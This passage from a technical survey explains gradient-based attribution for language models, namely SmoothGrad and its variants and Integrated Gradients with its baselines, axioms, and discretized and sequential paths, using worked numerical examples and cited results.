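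*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* evaluates the maps by eye and acknowledges that there was no ground truth. The comparison therefore can't be used to distinguish a map that is closer to what the classifier does from one that merely looks tidier. The paper also allows that the sharpening may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background.

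Visual coherence and the recommended noise level are both hard to apply to text. A coherent map of a photograph highlights one object, but the words that matter in a sentence can be far apart, so a tidy heat map of a sentence is not evidence that it highlights the right words. The recommended noise level also depends on pixel values having a fixed range.

### The gradient of a blurred score

SmoothGrad does have an exact mathematical meaning. Suppose we replace the target score at every input by its average over the surrounding noisy inputs:

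$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[S(x + \varepsilon)]$$

This blurs the score much as a soft-focus lens blurs a photograph. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, under mild conditions that Sarpong and Commey spell out, and so

$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla S(x + \varepsilon)]$$

With enough samples, SmoothGrad is therefore the vanilla gradient of the blurred score.

To see what the blurring does, let $S(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x)$, a straight line with a ripple. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.01, but it makes the slope, $1 + 2\cos(200x)$, vary between −1 and 3. At $x = 0$ the vanilla gradient is 3, although the score rises by only about 1 per unit over distances much longer than one ripple. Gaussian blurring multiplies the ripple by $e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}$, so SmoothGrad at $x = 0$ gives 1.27 with $\sigma = 0.01$ and almost exactly 1 with $\sigma = 0.02$.

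*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this stability. If the model's gradients have an upper limit, the expected SmoothGrad scores of two inputs differ by at most an amount proportional to that limit and to the distance between the inputs. This bound shrinks as $\sigma$ grows.

### Does SmoothGrad clean the gradient or add to it?

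Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reject the idea that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. Their argument starts from a Taylor expansion. Write $g$ for one entry of the gradient and $\partial_j$ for the derivative with respect to coordinate $j$. For small noise,

$$g(x + \varepsilon) \approx g(x) + \sum_j \varepsilon_j\, \partial_j g(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \varepsilon_j \varepsilon_k\, \partial_j \partial_k g(x)$$

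Now take the average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because positive and negative noise cancel. In the last term, $\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k$ averages zero for two different coordinates and $\sigma^2$ when $j = k$. Doing this for every entry of the gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)] \approx \nabla S(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \nabla(\Delta S)(x)$$

where $\Delta S$, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of $S$ with respect to every coordinate. That includes the coordinates of all the other tokens, so the correction for "companies" depends partly on how its slope bends when the embedding of "Europe" moves.

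Seo and colleagues continue the series to higher orders. They point out that the vanilla gradient remains in it unchanged and that no later term smooths it. They conclude that SmoothGrad adds information about higher-order derivatives, and conjecture that these derivatives are related to good explanations. They could not test this conjecture because computing the terms for a real network is intractable.

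But the ripple example shows that the smoothing can come from the higher-order terms. The table compares the vanilla gradient plus the first correction with the exact average at $x = 0$.

| $\sigma$ | Gradient plus first correction | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 0.01 | −1.00 | 1.27 |
| 0.02 | −13.00 | 1.00 |

The correction begins the smoothing by lowering the slope from 3. With more noise, it lowers it much too far, and the later terms bring the sum back to 1. The first correction is accurate only if the noise is small compared with the distance over which the gradient fluctuates, and in that case averaging hardly changes the gradient.

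The expansion also has a problem with ReLU networks, whose units output $\max(0, x)$. At $x = -0.005$, the slope and all higher derivatives of this function are zero, so the series gives a SmoothGrad score of zero. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the true score is 0.31, the share of noisy copies that are positive. Seo and colleagues reply that a network can approximate any smooth function closely. But functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes, as the ripple shows.

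This example also shows that SmoothGrad can relieve saturation, but only if the noise is large enough to reach a region where the score still changes.

SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of a blurred version of the model's function, for any amount of noise. Seo and colleagues are right that this is not a cleaner measurement of the gradient at the original input. The ripple's slope at zero is 3, but SmoothGrad gives the slope of the blurred function. If a model uses such fine structure, blurring removes part of what the model actually computes.

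### Absolute values, squares and variances

The average equals the gradient of the blurred score only if the gradients keep their signs. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, but they note that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Smilkov and colleagues' formula keeps the signs, but they took absolute values for their maps of photographs, where a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one can produce gradients of opposite sign.

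Two related methods summarise the noisy gradients differently. SquareGrad averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose four noisy copies give the gradients 1, 1, 1, 1 for one coordinate and 3, −3, 3, −3 for another.

| Summary | Steady coordinate | Fluctuating coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (SmoothGrad) | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | 1 | 3 |
| Mean of squares (SquareGrad) | 1 | 9 |
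| Variance (VarGrad) | 0 | 9 |

Only the signed mean gives the steady coordinate a higher score. For each coordinate, SquareGrad equals the square of the SmoothGrad value plus VarGrad, so a high SquareGrad value can come from either a consistent or an erratic influence. Seo and colleagues show that VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient. Adding a linear function to the target score shifts each coordinate's slope by a constant, so the variance stays the same. A token with a strong but steady effect can therefore get a VarGrad score of zero. This makes VarGrad a poor measure of importance, though it is useful for judging the precision of SmoothGrad.

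The same issue arises when reducing each token's gradient vector to a single score. Averaging the norms of the noisy gradients is like averaging absolute values, because opposite gradients no longer cancel. It is better to average the vectors first and then take the norm. The order makes no difference if the score is the dot product of the gradient with the clean embedding.

### The same slopes from a linear fit

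Agarwal and colleagues also link SmoothGrad to LIME, a method that needs no gradients. LIME changes the input in many ways, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. C-LIME, Agarwal and colleagues' variant for continuous inputs, adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input as SmoothGrad does, computes the target score for each copy and fits a linear function to the scores by least squares. The function's slopes are the attributions.

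With unlimited samples, these slopes equal the SmoothGrad scores. For one coordinate the proof needs only integration by parts. The normal density $\varphi$ has the derivative $\varphi'(\varepsilon) = -(\varepsilon/\sigma^2)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)$, and hence

$$\mathbb{E}[S'(x+\varepsilon)] = -\int S(x+\varepsilon)\,\varphi'(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\, S(x+\varepsilon)]}{\sigma^2}$$

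On the left is SmoothGrad's expected value. On the right is the covariance between the noise and the target score, divided by the variance of the noise, which is the slope of a least-squares line. A SmoothGrad value thus has a second reading: it is how much the target score tends to rise across the noisy copies when that coordinate rises by one unit. (The same integration by parts, with $g$ in place of $S$, shows that multiplying by noisy embeddings adds $\sigma^2$ times an average of second derivatives.)

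SmoothGrad and C-LIME differ considerably when the number of samples is limited. Seven tokens with 4,096 coordinates each have 28,672 slopes, and a least-squares fit without further assumptions needs more than that many runs of the model, whereas each backward pass in SmoothGrad gives an estimate of every slope. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of coordinates for SmoothGrad, but faster than linearly for C-LIME. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments on synthetic data and on data from fields such as online shopping and finance.

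Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, derive SmoothGrad in a related way, as the linear function whose slopes best match the model's gradients over the Gaussian neighbourhood. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the vanilla gradient. They also prove that a linear explanation that fits a nonlinear model in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other neighbourhood. Choosing $\sigma$ therefore means choosing which neighbourhood the explanation describes, and no value is right for every purpose.

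### How much noise a text can take

In high dimensions, noise that is small in each coordinate can add up to a long vector. A vector of $d$ independent noise values has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is $0.01 \times 64 = 0.64$, which may be close to the length of the embedding. The ratio of the noise's length to the embedding's is about $\sigma$ divided by the root mean square of the embedding's coordinates, since both lengths contain the factor $\sqrt{d}$. This ratio is easy to compute for any model and is a better guide to the relative size of the noise than $\sigma$ alone.

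Toolkits differ widely in their default settings for SmoothGrad. InterpretDL's version for images scales the noise to the input, with defaults of 10% of the pixel range and 50 samples. Captum uses a fixed $\sigma$ of 1.0 and 5 samples by default. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for language models that offers SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad, and by default explains the logit and multiplies gradients by the input. The library's documentation lists SmoothGrad defaults of $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10 samples, but the example on the same page uses 0.01 and 50.

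For example, suppose the model's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates with a typical size of 0.02, so that an embedding has a length of 1.28. The cosine in the last column is 1 if the noisy embedding still points in the original direction and near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

| Setting | $\sigma$ | Length of noise | Noise relative to embedding | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreto, documentation example | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
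| Interpreto, default | 0.1 | 6.4 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Captum, default | 1.0 | 64 | 50 | 0.02 |

In such a model, Captum's default $\sigma$ would effectively replace the sentence with noise. The same $\sigma$ would be moderate for embeddings 50 times as long, so a default that ignores the scale of the embeddings cannot suit every model.

Adding noise to a token's embedding produces a vector that is not the embedding of any token, whereas a photograph with some grain is still a photograph. The noise does not turn "companies" into a related word such as "firms" either, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at a right angle to the direction of any particular other embedding. The noise mostly leads to regions that contain no token embeddings. SmoothGrad therefore averages the model's behaviour over inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the blurred score may reflect how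 the model behaves on those inputs more than how it handles language.

Evidence that SmoothGrad can help with text comes from translation models. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) used saliency scores to link each translated word to a source word and compared the links with ones made by human annotators. For SmoothGrad, they added the noise to the embeddings.

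For a Transformer translating German into English, SmoothGrad cut the alignment error rate from 77.7 to 36.4 with the dot product, and from 51.1 to 36.4 with the mean of the absolute slopes. For a convolutional network, the error fell from 33.1 to 27.3 with the dot product but rose slightly, from 39.0 to 40.7, with the mean of the absolute slopes. Adding the same noise and averaging the Transformer's attention weights instead of its gradients raised the error from 53.4 to 55.8, so the gain did not come from averaging alone. However, these were small translation models, and agreement with human links tests only plausibility.

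For their later tests on language models, Ding and Koehn used 30 samples and a variance of "0.15 times the L2-norm of word embedding matrix", chosen by trial and checked on held-out data. The stated variance is hard to take literally. For a matrix of 50,000 rows and 1,000 columns with coordinates of typical size 0.02, the norm is about 141, so $\sigma$ would be 4.6, or 230 times the size of a coordinate. The rule also makes a variance proportional to a length, so multiplying all embeddings by a constant would change the relative amount of noise. It is worth checking the code before reusing the setting.

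There is no reliable default, so one can start with noise well below the length of the embeddings and try several levels. It also helps to record the target token's probability for every noisy copy. If "are" is the model's top prediction for the original sentence but has almost no probability in most copies, the average no longer describes that prediction. This is a good reason to reduce the noise, although a stable prediction does not prove that $\sigma$ is right.

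### How many samples

Because the noise is random, two runs of SmoothGrad give different scores. If a token's score has a standard deviation of $s$ across the noisy copies, the standard error of its average over $n$ copies is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. For a single coordinate of the gradient, $s^2$ is the VarGrad value, so VarGrad divided by $n$ is the squared standard error of SmoothGrad.

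Suppose two tokens' average scores differ by 0.3, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1 across the noisy copies. The standard error is 0.45 with 5 copies, 0.32 with 10 and 0.14 with 50. The difference is about twice its standard error with 50 copies but smaller than its standard error with 5 or 10, so a ranking from the smaller runs could easily be wrong. The standard deviation should be calculated from the difference between the two tokens within each copy, because both scores come from the same noise and may rise and fall together.

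Reducing each token's averaged gradient to its norm also introduces a bias when the sample is small, because random errors in the gradient tend to make it longer. Suppose a token's true average gradient has length 1, and each of its 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the copies. The averaged gradient then has a length of about 1.75 with 5 samples and 1.10 with 50. A token with a steady gradient of length 1.2 would rank below it with 5 samples but above it with 50. Using the dot product with the clean embedding instead avoids this bias, though the random error remains.

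The simplest safeguard is to repeat the computation with several new random seeds and check whether the ranking of the important tokens changes. If it does, $n$ is too small. If others need to reproduce the result exactly, it may be safest to save the noise as well as the seed, because Captum's developers note in the source code that its noise is hard to make deterministic. However, repeated runs reveal only sampling error. If the noise is far too large, the runs may agree closely but still describe inputs that have little to do with the original sentence.

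## Computing Integrated Gradients: baseline, path and completeness check

Saturation can hide an important input from the vanilla gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the vanilla gradient and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of 0, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would reduce $f$ from 1 to 0.

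Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight path from a baseline, here $x = 0$, to the input. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the increase in $f$ from the baseline to the input.

### The formula, and why the scores add up

For a language model, let $E$ be the grid of embeddings and $B$ a baseline grid of the same shape. The score of coordinate $j$ of token $i$ is

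$$\text{IG}_{ij} = (E_{ij} - B_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial E_{ij}}\big(B + \alpha\,(E - B)\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the token embeddings move together in a straight line from the baseline to the actual text. A token's score is the sum of the attributions of its embedding coordinates, which equals the dot product of its average gradient along the path with its difference from the baseline.

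These scores have a property called completeness: they add up to the target score of the actual input minus that of the baseline. To see why, write $h(\alpha) = S(B + \alpha(E - B))$ for the target score along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of $h$ is the sum of all the gradient entries, each multiplied by its own $E_{ij} - B_{ij}$. Integrating that sum gives the total of all the scores, and the fundamental theorem of calculus does the rest:

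$$\sum_{i,j} \text{IG}_{ij} = \int_0^1 h'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = h(1) - h(0) = S(E) - S(B)$$

Suppose the log-probability of "are" is −0.2 for the sentence about U.S. companies and −9.2 for the baseline. The scores of the seven words then add up to the difference, 9, and if "companies" scores 3, Integrated Gradients credits it with a third of the rise. If each token's score were the norm of its attribution vector instead of the sum of the vector's entries, the scores would no longer add up to the difference.

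The proof needs a gradient at almost every point of the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where this condition fails, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal all along this line, and the function has no gradient where they are equal. Software still returns a number, but the attribution depends on how the maximum is coded. If the code computes it as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, all the credit goes to $x_2$. Swapping the two inputs in the code gives all the credit to $x_1$. Two learned embeddings are unlikely to be exactly tied along a whole line, so this problem mostly affects toy examples.

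### The algorithm and the completeness check

A computer replaces the integral by a sum over $m$ points on the line:

```
E     = embedding_matrix[token_ids]
B     = baseline embeddings, same shape as E
total = 0
for k = 1 to m:
    P      = B + (k/m) * (E - B)
    logits = model(P) at the last position
    S      = target(logits)              # same target token every time
    total  = total + gradient of S with respect to P
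A = (E - B) * total / m                  # entry by entry
for each token i:
    score[i] = sum of A[i]
compare the sum of all scores with S(E) - S(B)
```

This takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, plus a forward pass for the baseline. The points don't depend on each other, so they can share a batch.

The last line is the completeness check, which can catch errors in approximating the integral. In the saturation example with 10 steps, the loop evaluates the gradient at $x = 0.2, 0.4, \ldots, 2.0$. Only the first four points have a slope of 1, because software usually treats the slope at the kink itself as 0. The result is $2 \times 4/10 = 0.8$ instead of 1. With 100 steps it is 0.98. Using the midpoint of each interval instead of its right-hand end gives exactly 1 here with only 10 steps, and is usually more accurate for the same number of steps.

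Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of its true value, and they advise adding steps if the check fails. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because the network was highly nonlinear.

Individual token scores can be inaccurate even when the discrepancy in the total is small, because errors of +0.5 on one word and −0.5 on another cancel in the sum. Doubling $m$ and checking whether the individual scores change can help reveal such errors. The completeness check also does not measure faithfulness, since exact integration passes it with any baseline.

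*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) reports results for a BERT model that classifies film reviews from SST-2, a standard set of labelled sentences. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 250 cut the completeness discrepancy from 0.304 to 0.055. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the 20% of words ranked most important, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. The extra steps made the integral more accurate, but the top-ranked words were not noticeably more important to the prediction.

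With a single step ($m = 1$), the loop visits only the actual input, so if the baseline is all zeros, the result is gradient times input. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes the gradient method as this special case of Integrated Gradients, but strictly that is true of gradient times input, not of the raw gradient. Someone who sets $m$ too low gets a result between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, and won't notice unless they run the completeness check.

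### What the axioms establish

Because Sundararajan and colleagues could not tell a model's errors from a method's by experiment, they started from properties that an attribution method ought to have:

- **Sensitivity (a).** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The vanilla gradient fails this in the saturation example. Completeness guarantees it, because the one feature must account for the whole difference.
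- **Sensitivity (b),** also called dummy. A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however differently their code or weights arrange the computation.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry preservation.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

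Integrated Gradients satisfies five axioms: implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity, completeness and symmetry preservation. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) also claimed that it is the only method of its kind to do so. The paper first claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy the first four axioms. It then claimed that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry.

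For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the attributions depend on the path from baseline to input. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit for the rise from 0 to 1. If $x_1$ moves first and $x_2$ second, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to rise, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. The reverse order gives it all to $x_1$. The Shapley method from game theory averages over both orders and gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. At (1, 3), only raising $x_1$ would increase the minimum, but setting either input to zero would reduce it to zero.

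The Shapley method is a counterexample to the first step of the claim, since an average over several routes has the four properties without being a path method. Sundararajan and colleagues mention such averages in a remark. Later critics found further counterexamples, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace to a theorem borrowed from economics about sharing the cost of a project among its users. Neural networks do not meet all of that theorem's assumptions. The repaired version adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline towards the input can never lower the model's score. The methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose routes never reverse direction in any coordinate.

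The second step fails because symmetry preservation applies only when the two features have equal values. It doesn't constrain the path at (1, 3), so a method could follow the straight line when the values are equal and move $x_1$ first when they are not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this with affine scale invariance, which requires that converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leave its score unchanged. Any input and baseline that differ in every feature can be rescaled to (1, 1, …) and (0, 0, …). The features then have equal values, so symmetry preservation forces the straight line, which stays straight when the features are scaled back.

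They prove three more characterisations. One replaces symmetry with proportionality, under which features that matter only through their sum share the credit in proportion to their values. Another requires that a feature whose slope is never smaller than another's get at least as much credit per unit of change. The third starts from how credit is split for products of powers. For $x_1^{100}\,x_2$ with both inputs at 2 and the baseline at 0, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the credit, while the Shapley method gives it half.

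Integrated Gradients is therefore unique only if one accepts these extra axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. Affine invariance is useful for text because rotating or stretching the embedding space, and adjusting the model to match, keeps straight lines straight and so leaves every word's total score unchanged. But the axioms do not select a baseline. They also do not establish faithfulness, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which proposes a different path for images. That path adds a picture's broad structure before its details, an order with no obvious counterpart in a sentence.

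### Baselines for text

Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should have a score close to zero and contain no signal. A score close to zero is not enough because someone can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the alteration.

Whether the baseline score should be near zero depends on the target. A probability near zero is desirable, but a log-probability near zero would mean that the model already gives the word a probability close to one. If the target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", a score near zero means that the model gives the two verbs about equal probability at the baseline, which makes the completeness sum easy to interpret.

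For images, a black picture meets both conditions reasonably well. For text, there are several candidates:

| Baseline | Reason to use it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Available in every model | Usually not the embedding of any token |
| Padding token | Meant to carry no content | Its embedding may be arbitrary |
| Mask token | Trained to stand for a missing word | Most decoders don't have one |
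| Mean embedding | Lies at the centre of the vocabulary | Not the embedding of a token |
| Space token | A real token that decoders know | Sometimes carries information |

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) uses the first four with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. An unknown-word token is another option if the vocabulary has one, though it represents an unfamiliar word rather than an absent one. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that steer language models, uses the space token and integrates over a model's internal vectors instead of its input.

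Some tokens should keep their actual embeddings in the baseline. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues set everything to zero except the start and end markers. The RoBERTa paper keeps the classification, separator and padding tokens. A token that is kept does not differ from the baseline, so its score is zero, and the model still receives its usual markers at every point on the line. For a decoder, the obvious tokens to keep are the start-of-text token and the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A whole system prompt can also be kept, so that the scores measure what the user's words contribute given that prompt.

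### Mask against padding

The best evidence on baselines for text comes from models with a mask token. Enguehard recommends using this token as the baseline because the embedding of an untrained padding token could happen to lie close to a particular word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token but suspect that training does change the padding embedding. In either case, nothing ensures that padding is neutral. Sinha Roy and Kundu compared a model's output on texts made up only of mask tokens or only of padding. The outputs were 1.36 for the mask token and 1.40 for padding with one token, 0.05 and 0.80 with 25 tokens, and 0.07 and 1.12 with 100 tokens.

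Enguehard tested both baselines on three classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT) and three sets of film reviews. Comprehensiveness rose with the mask in all nine combinations. On SST-2 the results for Integrated Gradients were:

| Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |

A second measure, log-odds, is the change in the log-probability of the predicted class when a filler token replaces the top words. The mask baseline also did better on this measure, but the comparison seems unfair, presumably because the filler token changed along with the baseline. Gradient times input does not use a baseline, yet its log-odds for BERT on SST-2 was −0.454 in the padding experiment and −0.263 in the mask experiment. Its comprehensiveness was 0.092 in both, so the table above is probably sound.

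This helps little with decoders. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest zeros or padding for them, but did not test either on a decoder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a decoder never learns to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper's model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the mask is a natural baseline. The paper also says that training covers the states along the path. That seems overstated, because the model trains on masks and words, but not on a vector halfway between the two.

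### Do unimportant words have short embeddings?

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the all-zero baseline by noting that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. If that is right, the zero vector is meaningful even though no token has it as an embedding.

Some later findings fit this. In the embedding matrix examined by *Traveling Words* (2023), "for", "an", "on" and "in" had the lowest norms. But the highest norms belonged to tokens such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate", which are rare rather than important. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which frequent tokens had smaller norms than rare ones. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) relates a vector's squared length to how informative the word is, which is closer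 to importance. The relation held approximately for contextual vectors from RoBERTa and Llama 2, but only when length was measured from the least informative vector instead of from zero. That result supports using an uninformative vector as the baseline more than using zeros.

*Traveling Words* suggests that the norms vary because the same matrix also serves as the model's output layer, a common design called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, after 10,000 training steps. In both the tied matrix and the untied output matrix, norms rose with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and fell for the most frequent tokens. In the untied input matrix, nearly all the norms were between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting values.

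With norms so nearly equal, the length of an input embedding does not separate important words from unimportant ones. OLMo-1B was still early in training, so the norms may have spread out later. But untied matrices are now common in larger models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2, and Qwen3 from 8 billion parameters upwards, according to Lopardo and colleagues. Smaller Qwen3 models and Gemma tie theirs. The 2017 argument is therefore not a reliable general reason for using the zero vector, and even in tied models embedding length mostly reflects word frequency.

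### Tokens near the baseline get little credit

The factor $E_{ij} - B_{ij}$ makes a token's score depend on its distance from the baseline. If two tokens have the same average gradient (1, 0) and differ from the baseline by (0.1, 0) and (1, 0), they score 0.1 and 1. A token identical to the baseline always scores zero. For example, if the baseline is the space token, the spaces that indent a line of Python code score zero, although they may determine what the model writes next. Changing the baseline changes these distances, so it can reverse the ranking of two tokens.

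*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) raises a related objection, using the example of a ReLU unit that stays inactive along the whole line from baseline to input. Every gradient is then zero, so Integrated Gradients assigns zero to every input. The paper treats this as a failure, but zero is correct because the unit outputs 0 at both ends of the line, leaving no difference to attribute. A user would be mistaken to choose a baseline with the same score as the input and then read the zeros as a sign that the inputs are unimportant.

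### Points on the line that are not words

Like SmoothGrad's noisy copies, the points between "companies" and a mask are not the embeddings of real tokens. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points may be misleading. Their method bends the path so that its points lie closer to the embeddings of real words.

The path search starts at the actual word and picks an anchor from that word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts every coordinate of the anchor that does not lie between the word and the baseline, which keeps the path from turning back. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.

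The adjustment moves the points away from the anchors again. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the average distance from a point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 on the straight line to 0.229 or 0.227, depending on the version. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310 or 0.307. Sanyal and Ren report that their method outperformed the others they tested in eight of nine combinations of classifier and dataset, always with padding as the baseline. People who ranked highlighted sentences by how well they justified the prediction also preferred the new method, which is evidence of plausibility.

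Whether closeness to words explains the gain is less clear. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, DistilBERT's log-odds on the IMDB film reviews were −0.834, where lower is better. The best version of their method reached −0.878 and the straight line −0.446, so random anchors gave about 90% of the improvement. They gave about two thirds on another set of reviews. Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask as baseline, and the straight line beat the discretized path on comprehensiveness and log-odds in all nine combinations.

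Discretized Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness in theory, since integrating gradients along any path from baseline to input does. In practice the completeness check becomes harder to pass, because adding points lengthens the path instead of refining it, and the error grows. Sanyal and Ren therefore insert midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds of this cut the error for DistilBERT on SST-2 from 4.9% to 1.9%, but log-odds worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

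Sinha Roy and Kundu found far larger errors for the same method, with medians between 30% and 110%. For DistilBERT on SST-2 with one round of midpoints, they report an error of 33%, while Sanyal and Ren report 3.7%. The two papers may define the percentage differently, but anyone using the method should measure the error on their own model.

Sinha Roy and Kundu try to control the path with a uniform variant, which places evenly spaced points on the straight line, looks for an anchor word near each one and adjusts it in the same way. The median completeness error drops to between 15% and 31%, still several times the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for. For DistilBERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.389, compared with 0.301 for the discretized method and 0.248 for the straight line. On a question-answering task, the gain over the straight line was small, from 0.732 to 0.742 for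 the first word of the answer.

But the uniform variant used the mask as its baseline, while the straight-line figures match those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. With the mask, Enguehard's straight line reached 0.445 for DistilBERT and 0.345 for BERT on SST-2, compared with 0.389 and 0.293 for the uniform variant. These numbers come from separate experiments, though the two papers' straight-line results with padding agree closely. For these classifiers, a better baseline seems to have helped more than a better path.

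### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's own objection to the straight line is that all the words change together, so the blended sentence may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word from the mask to its actual embedding while the others stay as they are. Write $E^{(i)}$ for the sentence with only word $i$ masked. Then

$$\text{SIG}_{ij} = \big(E_{ij} - E^{(i)}_{ij}\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial E_{ij}}\big(E^{(i)} + \alpha\,(E - E^{(i)})\big)\, d\alpha$$

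Enguehard adds up each word's coordinates and divides all the totals by a common norm, which does not affect the words' ranking. For BERT on SST-2, Enguehard's method had a comprehensiveness of 0.392, compared with 0.345 for Integrated Gradients. It scored higher on this measure in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Each word needs its own path, so a 25-word sentence needs 25, but with 10 steps on each path the method still scored 0.373, compared with 0.352 for Integrated Gradients with 250 steps.

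Completeness now holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij} = S(E) - S(E^{(i)})$$

The right-hand side is how much the target score falls when we mask word $i$, which we can measure directly with two runs of the model and no gradients. If the integration is exact, Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore ranks words just as masking them one at a time does, and the points along the path do not affect a word's total. For a text of 1,000 tokens, Sequential Integrated Gradients with 10 steps per word would take 10,000 forward and backward passes, while masking would take 1,001 forward passes. Enguehard reports about five days of computing for 2,000 long reviews with BERT, and did not compare the method with simple masking.

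The same identity explains why the words' scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full sentence and for one made entirely of masks. Enguehard measured a gap of 4.82 with 50 steps, and more steps would not eliminate it. Two small functions, both with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), show how the total can be too high or too low.

| Function | Total change | Integrated Gradients | Sequential |
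|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

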